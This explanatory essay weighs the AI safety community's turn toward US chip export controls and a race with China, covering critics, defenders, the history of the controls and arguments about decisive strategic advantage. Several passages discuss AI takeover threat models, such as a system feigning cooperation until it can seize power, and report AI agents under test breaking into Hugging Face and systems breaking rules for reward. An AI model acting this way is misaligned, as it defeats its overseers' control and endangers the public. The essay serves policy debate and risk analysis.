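# Was AI safety's hawkish turn on China a mistake? The case made by critics inside the field, and the replies

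## What is the dispute about?

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates, funders and laboratory staff whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Since about 2021, part of this community has supported US restrictions on selling advanced computer chips to China and argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI. Others in the community consider this hawkish turn a strategic mistake.

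The critics make three charges. The first is that talk of beating China gave companies and governments a respectable reason to race to build the systems that safety researchers feared. The second is that chip restrictions and talk of victory made it harder for the US and China to cooperate against a danger they share. The third is that, in Washington, the warning that a rival might get AI first replaced the warning that people might lose control of it. Defenders reply that the turn was realistic, because the competition with China existed whatever safety advocates said, and that the chip restrictions bought time to make AI safe.

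### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them, but definitions vary. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024) follows the AI researcher Shane Legg in defining AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, defines superintelligence in two ways, as AI that outdoes the brightest human minds in every domain or as AI that outdoes all of humanity put together.

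The Trump administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the White House said in September 2026 that President Trump and China's President Xi Jinping had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An official statement about "SI" may therefore refer to existing software.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems. Amadori and colleagues describe a range of ways it could happen. At one extreme, a single system behaves cooperatively until it is strong enough to seize power. At the other, people hand over one job after another in business, politics and administration until nobody can take the decisions back. Alignment, the technical work meant to prevent this, means giving AI systems goals that fit human interests and making sure those goals last as the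 systems grow more capable. Tegmark, a physicist whose group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, thinks companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to align or control it.

Compute is the field's word for the chips and computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It became the target of restrictions because a government can stop chips at a border much more easily than it can stop ideas. Export controls are the US rules that limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Sellers can still export some chips to China if they get a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the best chip China can buy this way is Nvidia's second-tier H200 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

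However, a company can train a model on chips it does not own. Chinese firms have rented time on American chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, and The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites an analyst's estimate that overseas centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department acted to restrict this, and data centres outside the US now need a licence before they can provide significant computing power to Chinese clients. The National's *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026) adds that the department is imposing more licence requirements on exports of AI technology to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it sees too high a risk that the technology will end up in China.

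A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The idea rests on a chain of conjectures, which Amadori and colleagues lay out in order:

1. AI systems become able to do most or all of the work of AI research, so that better AI produces better AI at a quickening pace.
2. Whoever reaches that point first, even by a small margin, pulls further ahead, because the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's.
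3. The leader turns its AI into military technology, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, coordinated drone swarms, or missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.
4. The leader can then disarm its opponents cheaply, by force or by threat, and keep them from catching up.

Somebody who accepts the whole chain will think that a lead of a few months could settle the future of the world. But the chain also assumes that the winner stays in control of its own AI, and Amadori and colleagues locate the main division among experts here. Those who hold what they call the dominance doctrine assume that the operators of a superintelligence will be able to control it. Those who hold the extinction doctrine largely share the forecast of fast and enormous progress, but expect the operators to fail. Tegmark likewise observes that the people he is attacking agree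 with him that smarter-than-human machines could take over, but predict that their own side will keep control of them. A reader who commented on his essay raised a second question, whether loss of control is really more dangerous than authoritarian rule that never ends. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship more than runaway machines has a reason to want a lead even if they accept Tegmark's argument about control.

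Diplomats distinguish Track I talks, which are official talks between governments, from Track II talks, in which scholars, scientists and former officials meet without authority to commit anyone. The US–China dialogue on "superintelligence" that Bessent described (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026) is Track I. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are Track II, and their 2024 meeting in Beijing produced a statement proposing red lines for AI development, including that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.

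### Three things called "hawkish"

AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* says that strategy for AGI "lacks a shared vocabulary", and that people talk past each other about plans that include both imposing export controls and removing them. "Hawkish" is a good example. People use it for three things, and a person can hold one without the others. The first is support for chip controls, which is a position on a policy. The second is the argument for a democratic lead, which concerns an aim, namely that the US and its allies should reach powerful AI first and stay ahead of authoritarian states. The third is the race framing, which describes AI policy as a contest with China that one side will win.

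Someone who wants AI development to slow down everywhere, and has no interest in an American victory, might support chip controls because they reduce the number of companies near the frontier. The same person might also want new limits on American companies.

People who want democracies to lead in AI often support chip controls too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, combines the two in what he calls the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies scales AI quickly and restricts its rivals' access to chips. But wanting a democratic lead does not require racing at full speed. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander grants that the more important AI is, the more important it is for the free world to have it first. He denies that this is a reason to oppose safety rules, because he thinks their effect on the competition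 is "so small that even the sign is uncertain".

The race framing is also common among people who want fewer chip controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026, quotes David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, who defines winning the race as "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, selling chips abroad is progress in the race. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. So you can infer almost nothing about someone's view of chip controls from their use of the word "race".

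People also disagree about how separate the three are in practice. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Zvi 2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes often about AI risk, accused the US government of being determined to lose the AI race in the name of winning it. He added that if winning is the priority, the least one can do is try to win. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that this illustrated "a surprisingly common mistake from the AI safety community". Mowshowitz's statement is conditional, so it does not commit him to the race. But it is still advice on how to win one, and an official who already believes in the race can follow it and ignore the condition.

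A more direct challenge came in November 2024, after a US congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-style" programme to build AI as smart as humans or smarter (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, Reuters). Larks (2024) posted the news, under the title *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and to which many people in AI safety belong. "And we contributed to this," one commenter wrote. Another, Karthik Tadepalli, argued that nobody can back chip controls and stay out of the race. He said the controls are a declaration of hostility and force the US and Chinese economies apart, leaving each country with less to lose from an arms race and more to gain. He concluded that AI policy people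 who support the controls must find an arms race acceptable.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, would not go as far as Tadepalli. He said he had thought at the time that the work on export controls was bad and likely to make race dynamics worse, and that he still thought so. His version is easier to defend, because Tadepalli infers what a policy's supporters must be willing to accept from what the policy does, and they may have expected it to have a different effect.

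### Critics inside the field and outside it

A critic counts as inside AI safety if they share the concern about catastrophic AI risk, regardless of their employer or their opinion of the Chinese government. Tegmark, Habryka, Ngo and the forum user alesziegler all qualify. Alesziegler, who gives the plainest version of the inside position, argues that if superintelligence is close, the right response is an immediate international pause. A pause needs trust between the US and China, and hostile steps on AI destroy that trust. On this view, chip controls make sense only for someone very confident that a superintelligence built in America or another liberal democracy would turn out well for humanity. The argument would not persuade someone who considers AI an ordinary industry.

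Insiders on both sides often share funders and institutions. The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. It also funded two of the research institutes that, according to the article, appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China and AI.

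In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025), Tegmark divides the community into a camp that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" and a camp that says not to race at all. The first camp usually argues that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, partly because of China. As evidence for the split, Tegmark points to two public statements. People from both camps, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He offered the 2025 statement against superintelligence to the heads of all the leading US AI companies, and none of them signed.

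Tegmark belongs to one of the camps he describes, and his division doesn't quite match the one between supporters and critics of the hawkish turn, since a person can want both a ban on superintelligence and chip controls to help enforce it. It is also unclear how many people are on each side. A user who shared his post on the effective altruism forum lamented that most of that movement had joined the racers. Another user answered with a poll of forum readers that had received 39 votes. Only 5 per cent wanted to speed up AI in a safe US laboratory, while 39 per cent wanted either a pause now or no AGI ever. The first user replied that the poll left out the large donors and leading organisations, which hold the money and the power. A poll of 39 volunteers can't settle the matter, but the exchange helps clarify that critics mostly object to the influential part of the community, the people who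 advise governments and run laboratories.

Outside critics attack the same policies for reasons that would stand even if AI posed no catastrophic risk. On the left, Phenomenal World (2025) treats American chip policy as a form of empire, with business leaders steering state power abroad much as the economist John A. Hobson described at the start of the twentieth century. Some analysts of China policy object that technology restrictions damage both economies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which has "no winners, many losers" in its subtitle, criticises President Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the Washington think tanks that backed measures against China. It also says that the idea of compute as a strategic chokepoint first became popular in AI alignment circles, which insiders agree is true. Chip sellers have the simplest motive, which is that they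 want to sell to China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was for years among the loudest advocates in Washington for these sales. He resigned as chief executive in November 2026 over his ties to a businesswoman whom US security services suspect of spying for China, but was back in the job by 23 November.

These allies want incompatible things. Nvidia wants as much AI as possible to run on its chips, including in China. Tegmark wants nobody to deploy AGI until its makers can give quantitative guarantees of safety. But an outsider can still be right about a fact that matters to insiders. Phenomenal World thinks the controls are at least as likely to have pushed China to build better chips of its own as to have held it back. If they did push China to build better chips, that weakens the claim that the controls bought time.

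### Chronology

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017.

- 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
- 2021: The US National Security Commission on AI calls for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.
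- October 2024: Amodei sets out the entente strategy, and Tegmark attacks it as a "suicide race".
- November 2024: A congressional commission proposes a Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI.
- July 2025: The Trump administration's AI Action Plan declares a race for "global dominance" in AI.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.
- November 2026: Washington curbs China's remote use of US chips; days later Trump and Xi agree to keep humans involved in military AI decisions.

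## How did people in AI safety come to back chip controls and a democratic lead?

In 2018 the usual advice in AI safety was to avoid talk of a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was an early statement of this advice. The two Cambridge researchers granted that the talk reflected something real, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced plans for global leadership. But they thought the race narrative alone, like an actual race, could give developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. They looked for ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh has not changed his mind, and now calls the race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

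Other specialists agreed. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best-paper award at that year's AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) said the growing "arms race" rhetoric went against what experts recommended. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argued that race thinking makes precautions, cooperation and dialogue less likely whether or not the race is real, though it added that a race had in practice begun long ago. Even Dario Amodei, who later proposed the entente strategy, said in 2017 that a US–China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", according to The Cairo Review.

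Private opinion may have shifted before these public statements. In the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on the proposed Manhattan Project-style programme, one participant recalled that "we need to beat China" was the mainstream view in the movement just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Another did not remember this. If the first is right, most of the change happened between 2018 and 2022, while the chip controls were being developed.

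### How a safety idea came to point at China

Paul Triolo, the technology analyst who wrote the Cairo Review essay, traces the controls to two sources. One is compute governance, the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the hardware it needs. Early papers by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom indirectly helped introduce the idea in AI alignment circles. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, whose authors included Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and future Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, then highlighted compute as a key factor. The early proponents worried about misuse by anyone, including terrorists. In 2021 and 2022, on Triolo's account, the concern narrowed to China, as an authoritarian state that could misuse AI and could exploit AGI for strategic gain if it reached AGI first.

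The other source is choke-point thinking, which came from national security policy. A choke point is a technology that a rival needs and can't make for itself. The first Trump administration tried the approach on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes a clumsy start. In 2019 the administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that cannot receive American technology without a licence. Suppliers kept selling to Huawei, arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports.

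In 2020 the administration responded with the foreign direct product rule, an obscure provision that extends US jurisdiction to goods made anywhere in the world with American inputs or know-how. Washington could now bar the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from selling to Huawei, even though TSMC's chips never entered the US. The administration also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to hold back the most advanced chipmaking machines.

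This legal tool made compute governance practical. Anyone who wants to govern AI through its hardware needs a state that has power over the chip supply chain and is willing to use it. By 2021 the United States had that power and was willing to use it to hold back China. A safety researcher who wanted to restrict compute for everybody, including American companies, had nobody in Washington who would back the idea. That probably explains much of the narrowing that Triolo describes.

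### The people who wrote the controls

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was one of two institutions outside the administration that worked out the policy. Congress had set it up to study how AI could strengthen national security, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired it. Its 2021 report called for controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China, "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain". He added that the Trump administration had shown that the regulatory tools to cut China off already existed.

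The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, was separately working on the same idea. Its head, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He also worked at the national security commission. In September 2020 he urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral export controls on chipmaking equipment. Three CSET scholars, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, called in co-authored reports for the US and its allies to tighten control over the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, considers the commission and CSET the two most influential non-government institutions in this debate.

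Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was a major donor to CSET. It also funded RAND, the research institute that Matheny later ran, and had given OpenAI $30 million. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which reports the RAND and OpenAI links, and it supports the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. The article nonetheless criticizes a policy that the foundation helped to foster.

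Transformer also reports that the magazine WIRED traced the key work on the controls to several people whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. The Wire China adds Khan and McGuire, and says that by 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration, in that office and the National Security Council.

As early as the presidential transition, they had instructions to begin work on controls for chipmaking equipment. With the backing of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, they turned their earlier proposals into a plan. They then extended it to AI chips themselves, and used the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from selling to China too. A former Commerce official said the team "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Several former officials describe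 Chhabra as a key architect, who won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments.

Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but the US was still trying to bring in Japan and the Netherlands, and the talks were slow. Nvidia was about to begin full production of its most powerful chip, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China answered with missile launches and naval manoeuvres around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a response to this, but that the exercises created an "enabling environment" and made clear that the US had to move fast. That month the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its two flagship AI chips to China.

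On 16 September Sullivan said in a speech that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China in technologies like semiconductors was no longer enough and that the US had to keep as large a lead as possible. The rules came out on 7 October, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow at the end of January 2023. The policy of keeping well ahead of China in chips and AI was later named after Sullivan, and The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) credits him with a leading role in shaping it.

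### How much of this was AI safety's doing?

Some critics hold AI safety people almost entirely responsible for the chip controls. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, which the socialist magazine published in February 2024, argues that the October 2022 controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET, which it describes as aligned with effective altruism. Its evidence is that senior White House figures who could dictate the controls were members and alumni of CSET, and in that role had spoken and written at length about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI. Triolo's claim is similar but milder. He thinks former CSET officials drove the administration's work on export controls and heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking.

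The Wire China's interviews confirm that the people who proposed the controls went on to write them. But "directed" overstates the advisers' power. Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China, although he wanted these particular controls to be narrow. Members of both parties in Congress welcomed the policy, and Republicans asked for more. The Trump administration had pioneered the crucial legal tool. An administration with no CSET alumni would probably still have restricted China's chip industry in some way.

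It is less obvious that it would have cut off AI chips in 2022. The team's first instructions concerned chipmaking equipment, and the chips were added as an extension of the plan. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis said one of the biggest surprises of the rules was that Nvidia's AI chips could not go to China at all. I would expect the network to have made a difference here, because CSET and the commission had been making the case for singling out AI chips before most politicians had thought about AI.

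Another problem with Jacobin's charge is that working at CSET did not make someone an AI safety person. Matheny was one, judging by his earlier research. The evidence for the others is thinner, since a foundation's grant to an employer is weak evidence of what its employees fear. The administration publicly justified the controls on military grounds. According to Triolo, it relied on the danger that China would use advanced chips in supercomputers to model weapons, and on the supposed closeness of Chinese companies to the armed forces. Transformer reports that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out, which was the month after the controls. Fear of AGI may therefore have mattered more in the decisions to tighten the rules in October 2023 and January 2025 than in the original decision.

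Sullivan told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), "I personally am not an AI doomer," though in the same interview he warned that AI could lead to catastrophe and said that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for it. The column reports that every background conversation with Biden's high command came back to China, and that officials calculated every move to stop China from getting ahead in AI. "Nothing else matters, they basically said." This is two columnists' paraphrase of officials they do not name. But if it is even roughly accurate, the officials who adopted chip controls valued them mainly as a way to compete with China, whatever the controls' supporters in AI safety had hoped for.

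People inside the movement disagree about what CSET stood for. In the same forum thread of November 2024, one participant said it was known for being "very anti-escalatory towards China". Under Matheny, he said, CSET had published research debunking exaggerated claims about Chinese progress in AI, and effective altruists supported this work because they thought false fears were making an arms race more likely. Another participant replied that export controls are "a pretty central example of hawkishness", and that the writing in favour of them was mostly about beating China. The first participant conceded that the effect of the export-control work was more ambiguous, and that some of the people behind it liked that it set China back without directly speeding up AI in America.

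I think both descriptions are accurate, because the same institution, and sometimes the same person, produced both kinds of work. In March 2021 Khan testified to the Senate in favour of chip controls that would "ensure that democracies lead in advanced chips". He also asked the US to look for ways to collaborate with China to build confidence and avoid "races to the bottom". CSET's scholars could want a lead over China and oppose panic about it without contradicting themselves. It is unclear whether anybody in government took the advice about collaboration.

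One commenter in the thread suggested, though he wasn't sure, that many safety advocates became hawkish only after spending time in Washington, where people are penalised for saying both that AI will be extremely powerful and that there is no urgency about beating China to it. Oliver Habryka had heard rumours that many policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, but he put the chance that this was true at about 50 per cent and asked the people concerned to state their positions. Another participant checked who had testified to the congressional commission behind the Manhattan Project proposal. The only organisation with ties to effective altruism was CSET, and on a quick reading its two testimonies didn't clearly support or oppose an arms race.

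### The argument for a lead

The fullest statements of the hawkish case appeared in 2024, so they cannot have caused the chip controls, which began in 2022. But they gave people in AI safety a reason to support those controls and to want more.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. On 4 June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. According to Lawfare, he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on its thesis. Transformer says the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* makes his case on China.

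The argument begins with the claim that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, even over a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could have the same effect.

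He then argues that China can compete. In 2024 Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation of Nvidia's older A100, and he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse than its Nvidia equivalent in performance per dollar. He expected electric power to be a tighter constraint than chips, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the US has in total. American companies were ahead in algorithms, but their security was so poor that he thought China could steal the algorithms.

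This step is hard to reconcile with support for chip controls. Aschenbrenner calls the controls "incredibly prescient", but if 7-nanometre chips are good enough and China can build power stations faster than anyone, the controls can do no more than raise China's costs. He argues most strongly for securing the AI laboratories against spies.

The third step is that a dictatorship with robot forces and AI surveillance could last for ever, because its ruler would not depend, as past dictators did, on soldiers and police who might refuse to obey. Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its errors, so his argument doesn't rest on American values being superior. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* accuses advocates of racing of assuming that American values are better than everyone else's, or of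 not caring what would be good for other countries. Aschenbrenner's reasoning only partly answers this, because a country that dominates all others can also stop listening to correction.

The strength of the third step depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. One participant in the forum thread said that pushing for an arms race is wrong even if there is only a 5 per cent chance that alignment is hard. Another replied that most supporters of a race consider an AI that faithfully serves the Chinese government about as bad as an AI that nobody controls. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the choice depends on how much a race changes the likelihood of each, and a supporter who puts the chance of a Chinese victory above 5 per cent will not find the 5 per cent risk decisive. Someone then called it unreasonable to treat the outcomes as equally bad, since China's values presumably include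 people existing and having mostly good lives. A person who accepts that point needs far more confidence in alignment before a race looks worthwhile.

The fourth step is aimed at people in AI safety. Aschenbrenner expects the period when AI systems start to improve themselves to be extremely dangerous, and thinks developers may have to stop for six months in the middle of it, or divert much of their computing power to alignment research. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. On this argument, people who want to be careful should also want to beat China.

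In the last steps of his argument, Aschenbrenner rejects an early agreement with China but proposes a later one. He calls hopes for an AI safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that takes AI seriously enough to sign one will also understand that a few months' advantage could be permanent, so it will be tempted to cheat and will expect the other side to cheat. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could overwhelm the other by breaking the agreement. Once it is clear that the US will win, he wants it to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs if China accepts rules on safety and proliferation. He admits that a country about to lose might attack instead, and presents the offer partly as a way to prevent that.

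Four months later, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei set out a similar plan, the entente strategy, and credited the idea to a draft from RAND. The coalition would aim for military superiority and offer the economic benefits of AI to countries that sided with it, until its adversaries were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". According to Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries would have to become liberal democracies as their part of the bargain. This is a much greater demand than Aschenbrenner's, which would leave the Chinese government alone at home, and it's hard to see why the Chinese Communist Party would prefer it to almost any other outcome. Tegmark rejected the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, but reported that it was gaining support in the AI safety community as well as among national security and technology people. He wrote that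 some of them privately called it "crush China".

In January 2026 Amodei published a long sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning to the world. Amodei asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state in about 2027, when a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world. Its 50 million inhabitants are all more capable than any Nobel laureate and think far faster than people. The adviser's first worry is what the inhabitants themselves want. A later worry is that a dictator or a rogue company controls the country and uses it to dominate everyone else. Loss of control and authoritarian victory are thus part of the same security briefing, which makes it easy for a reader to worry about both.

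Amodei's estimate of the danger from misaligned AI helps explain why he is willing to seek a lead. He denies that misaligned AI is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but considers it a real risk that is not trivial to address. Arriving first would be worth nothing to him if he thought catastrophe was nearly certain, and he would have no use for the extra time if he thought the risk was negligible. The essay also limits what democracies may do with their advantage. Its central demand, according to The Decoder, is that they must not let their use of AI turn them into something like the autocracies they oppose. Critics reply that Anthropic stokes fear to limit competition, and point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

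In practice, Amodei's 2024 position reverses what he said in 2017, but the two are closer in theory. The warnings of 2017 and 2018 were about competitors who cut corners because they are afraid of losing, and Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be disastrous. He and Amodei propose getting so far ahead that the race is no longer close. That works only if restricting China's chips and speeding up AI development at home widen the lead, and if the leader then uses the time gained to work on safety.

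## Would winning the race make anyone safe?

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark objects to the entente strategy because he thinks finishing first does a country no good if it can't control what it has built. He calls this a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser.

His argument has four steps. If the West tries to dominate by scaling AI quickly, China will almost certainly do the same. Both sides will then cut corners on safety to win. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it. Machines that are smarter than people and don't share human aims will then take power from the government that built them as well as from its rivals. The argument doesn't depend on whether AGI is three years away or thirty, only on whether it arrives before the means to control it.

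Tegmark gives several reasons for thinking that whoever builds AGI won't be able to control it. Most alignment work trains language models not to say bad things, which he thinks is different from training them not to want bad things. He compares this to a committed Nazi learning never to reveal his views. He expects the first AGI to be a hybrid that combines a language model with memory, databases and other software, and he thinks research on controlling hybrids is barely a field yet. The leading companies also put far less into control than into capabilities. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He said any company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, because it would want its competitors to have the plan too in case one of them won the race.

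Some readers took up the challenge. One proposed training models on large sets of artificial examples of human values before they become capable enough to fool their evaluators. Tegmark replied that the proposal came with no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk, although regulators demand such limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Another reader, who works full-time on alignment, thought there were decent plans for hybrids and that this was "not clearly a suicide race". This reader had avoided promoting the details because explaining how to align an AI agent means explaining how to build one. That can be an honest reason to keep a plan quiet, contrary to what Tegmark said. But the reader agreed that a promising plan doesn't justify rushing ahead before anyone has tested it.

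Events since then have made the worry more concrete without settling it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say there is already evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward. They cite investigations of a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. But they describe a takeover as uncertain. Tegmark's conclusion that both sides lose holds only if control is close to hopeless. Someone who puts the risk of a takeover at 20 per cent will see the race as very dangerous but still winnable.

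### Can a lead be both decisive and safe?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument doesn't depend on Tegmark's pessimism. They start from what people who want to race already believe, that the first country to build superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and ask what else must be true if that is.

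They argue that the advantage would be decisive only if capability jumped extremely fast. If progress were gradual, other countries would build their own systems and stay roughly level, or would see the danger early and stop the project by force. But a very fast jump would also make the system hardest to control, because a method that works on one system may fail on another that is orders of magnitude more capable, and the developers would have very little time to invent a new one. A system able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it. So anyone who believes that winning would bring a decisive advantage should expect a higher risk of losing control, and a worse outcome if that happens.

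A supporter of racing can accept this and still hope that AI will help solve the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but try to state the best case for it. The argument is that researchers must study powerful systems to learn how to control them, and that such systems could do alignment research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align stronger systems. If that works, faster progress in AI brings faster progress in alignment, and slowing down gains little.

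Critics argue that if racing makes AI development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before a more dangerous one replaces it. They add that competition draws people and computing power away from safety. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous abilities, which are of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when the result is bad.

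This arithmetic applies to a country that races at full speed to the end. Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the leader uses part of its lead to work on alignment, could give researchers more time than a close race would, but only if the leader stops racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that he assumes a US government that regards safety as an important goal. They write that the current administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims.

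A long lead may also provoke the country falling behind to attack before it is too late. Katzke and Futerman think a country could race without a significant risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but in that case they aren't racing to build it and there is no need to beat them. The country might hide its progress, but a project with enormous data centres and power supplies is hard to hide. Or its rivals might believe they have a good chance of winning, which requires a close race with no time to spare for safety.

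Anyone who wants a long lead to allow time for caution faces a serious problem, because a lead that long is also long enough to frighten China into attacking American data centres or chip factories. Good security doesn't solve this, because stopping Chinese spies from stealing the leading models preserves the lead but gives China a stronger reason to use force.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Politicians will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it's hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the US risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a strike would become much more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself faster and faster. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for a crisis to start.

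War could also start by mistake. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a country that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike has a reason to fire early. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, but a government that wrongly believed its weapons were vulnerable would have the same reason to fire.

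### What would the winner do?

In November 2024 the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked supporters of a race to suppose that they had won it, and that America had AGI a year, or at most two, before China. "Then what?" he asked. His comment appears at the end of *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete.

Gwern argued that other countries would start racing at once, because they would know that AGI was possible and could copy or steal much of it. The winner could use its year's lead to hack Chinese AI programmes. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, or license its AGI to Beijing. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of 10 per cent economic growth before the Chinese systems arrived. He thought the reply that the AGIs would come up with something was unserious, because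 the country might be unwilling to carry out any of the plans that would work. He added that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked what they would do with their own lead once it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no real rival project. After the US built the bomb, it had a short monopoly and the Soviet Union had a reason to build its own.

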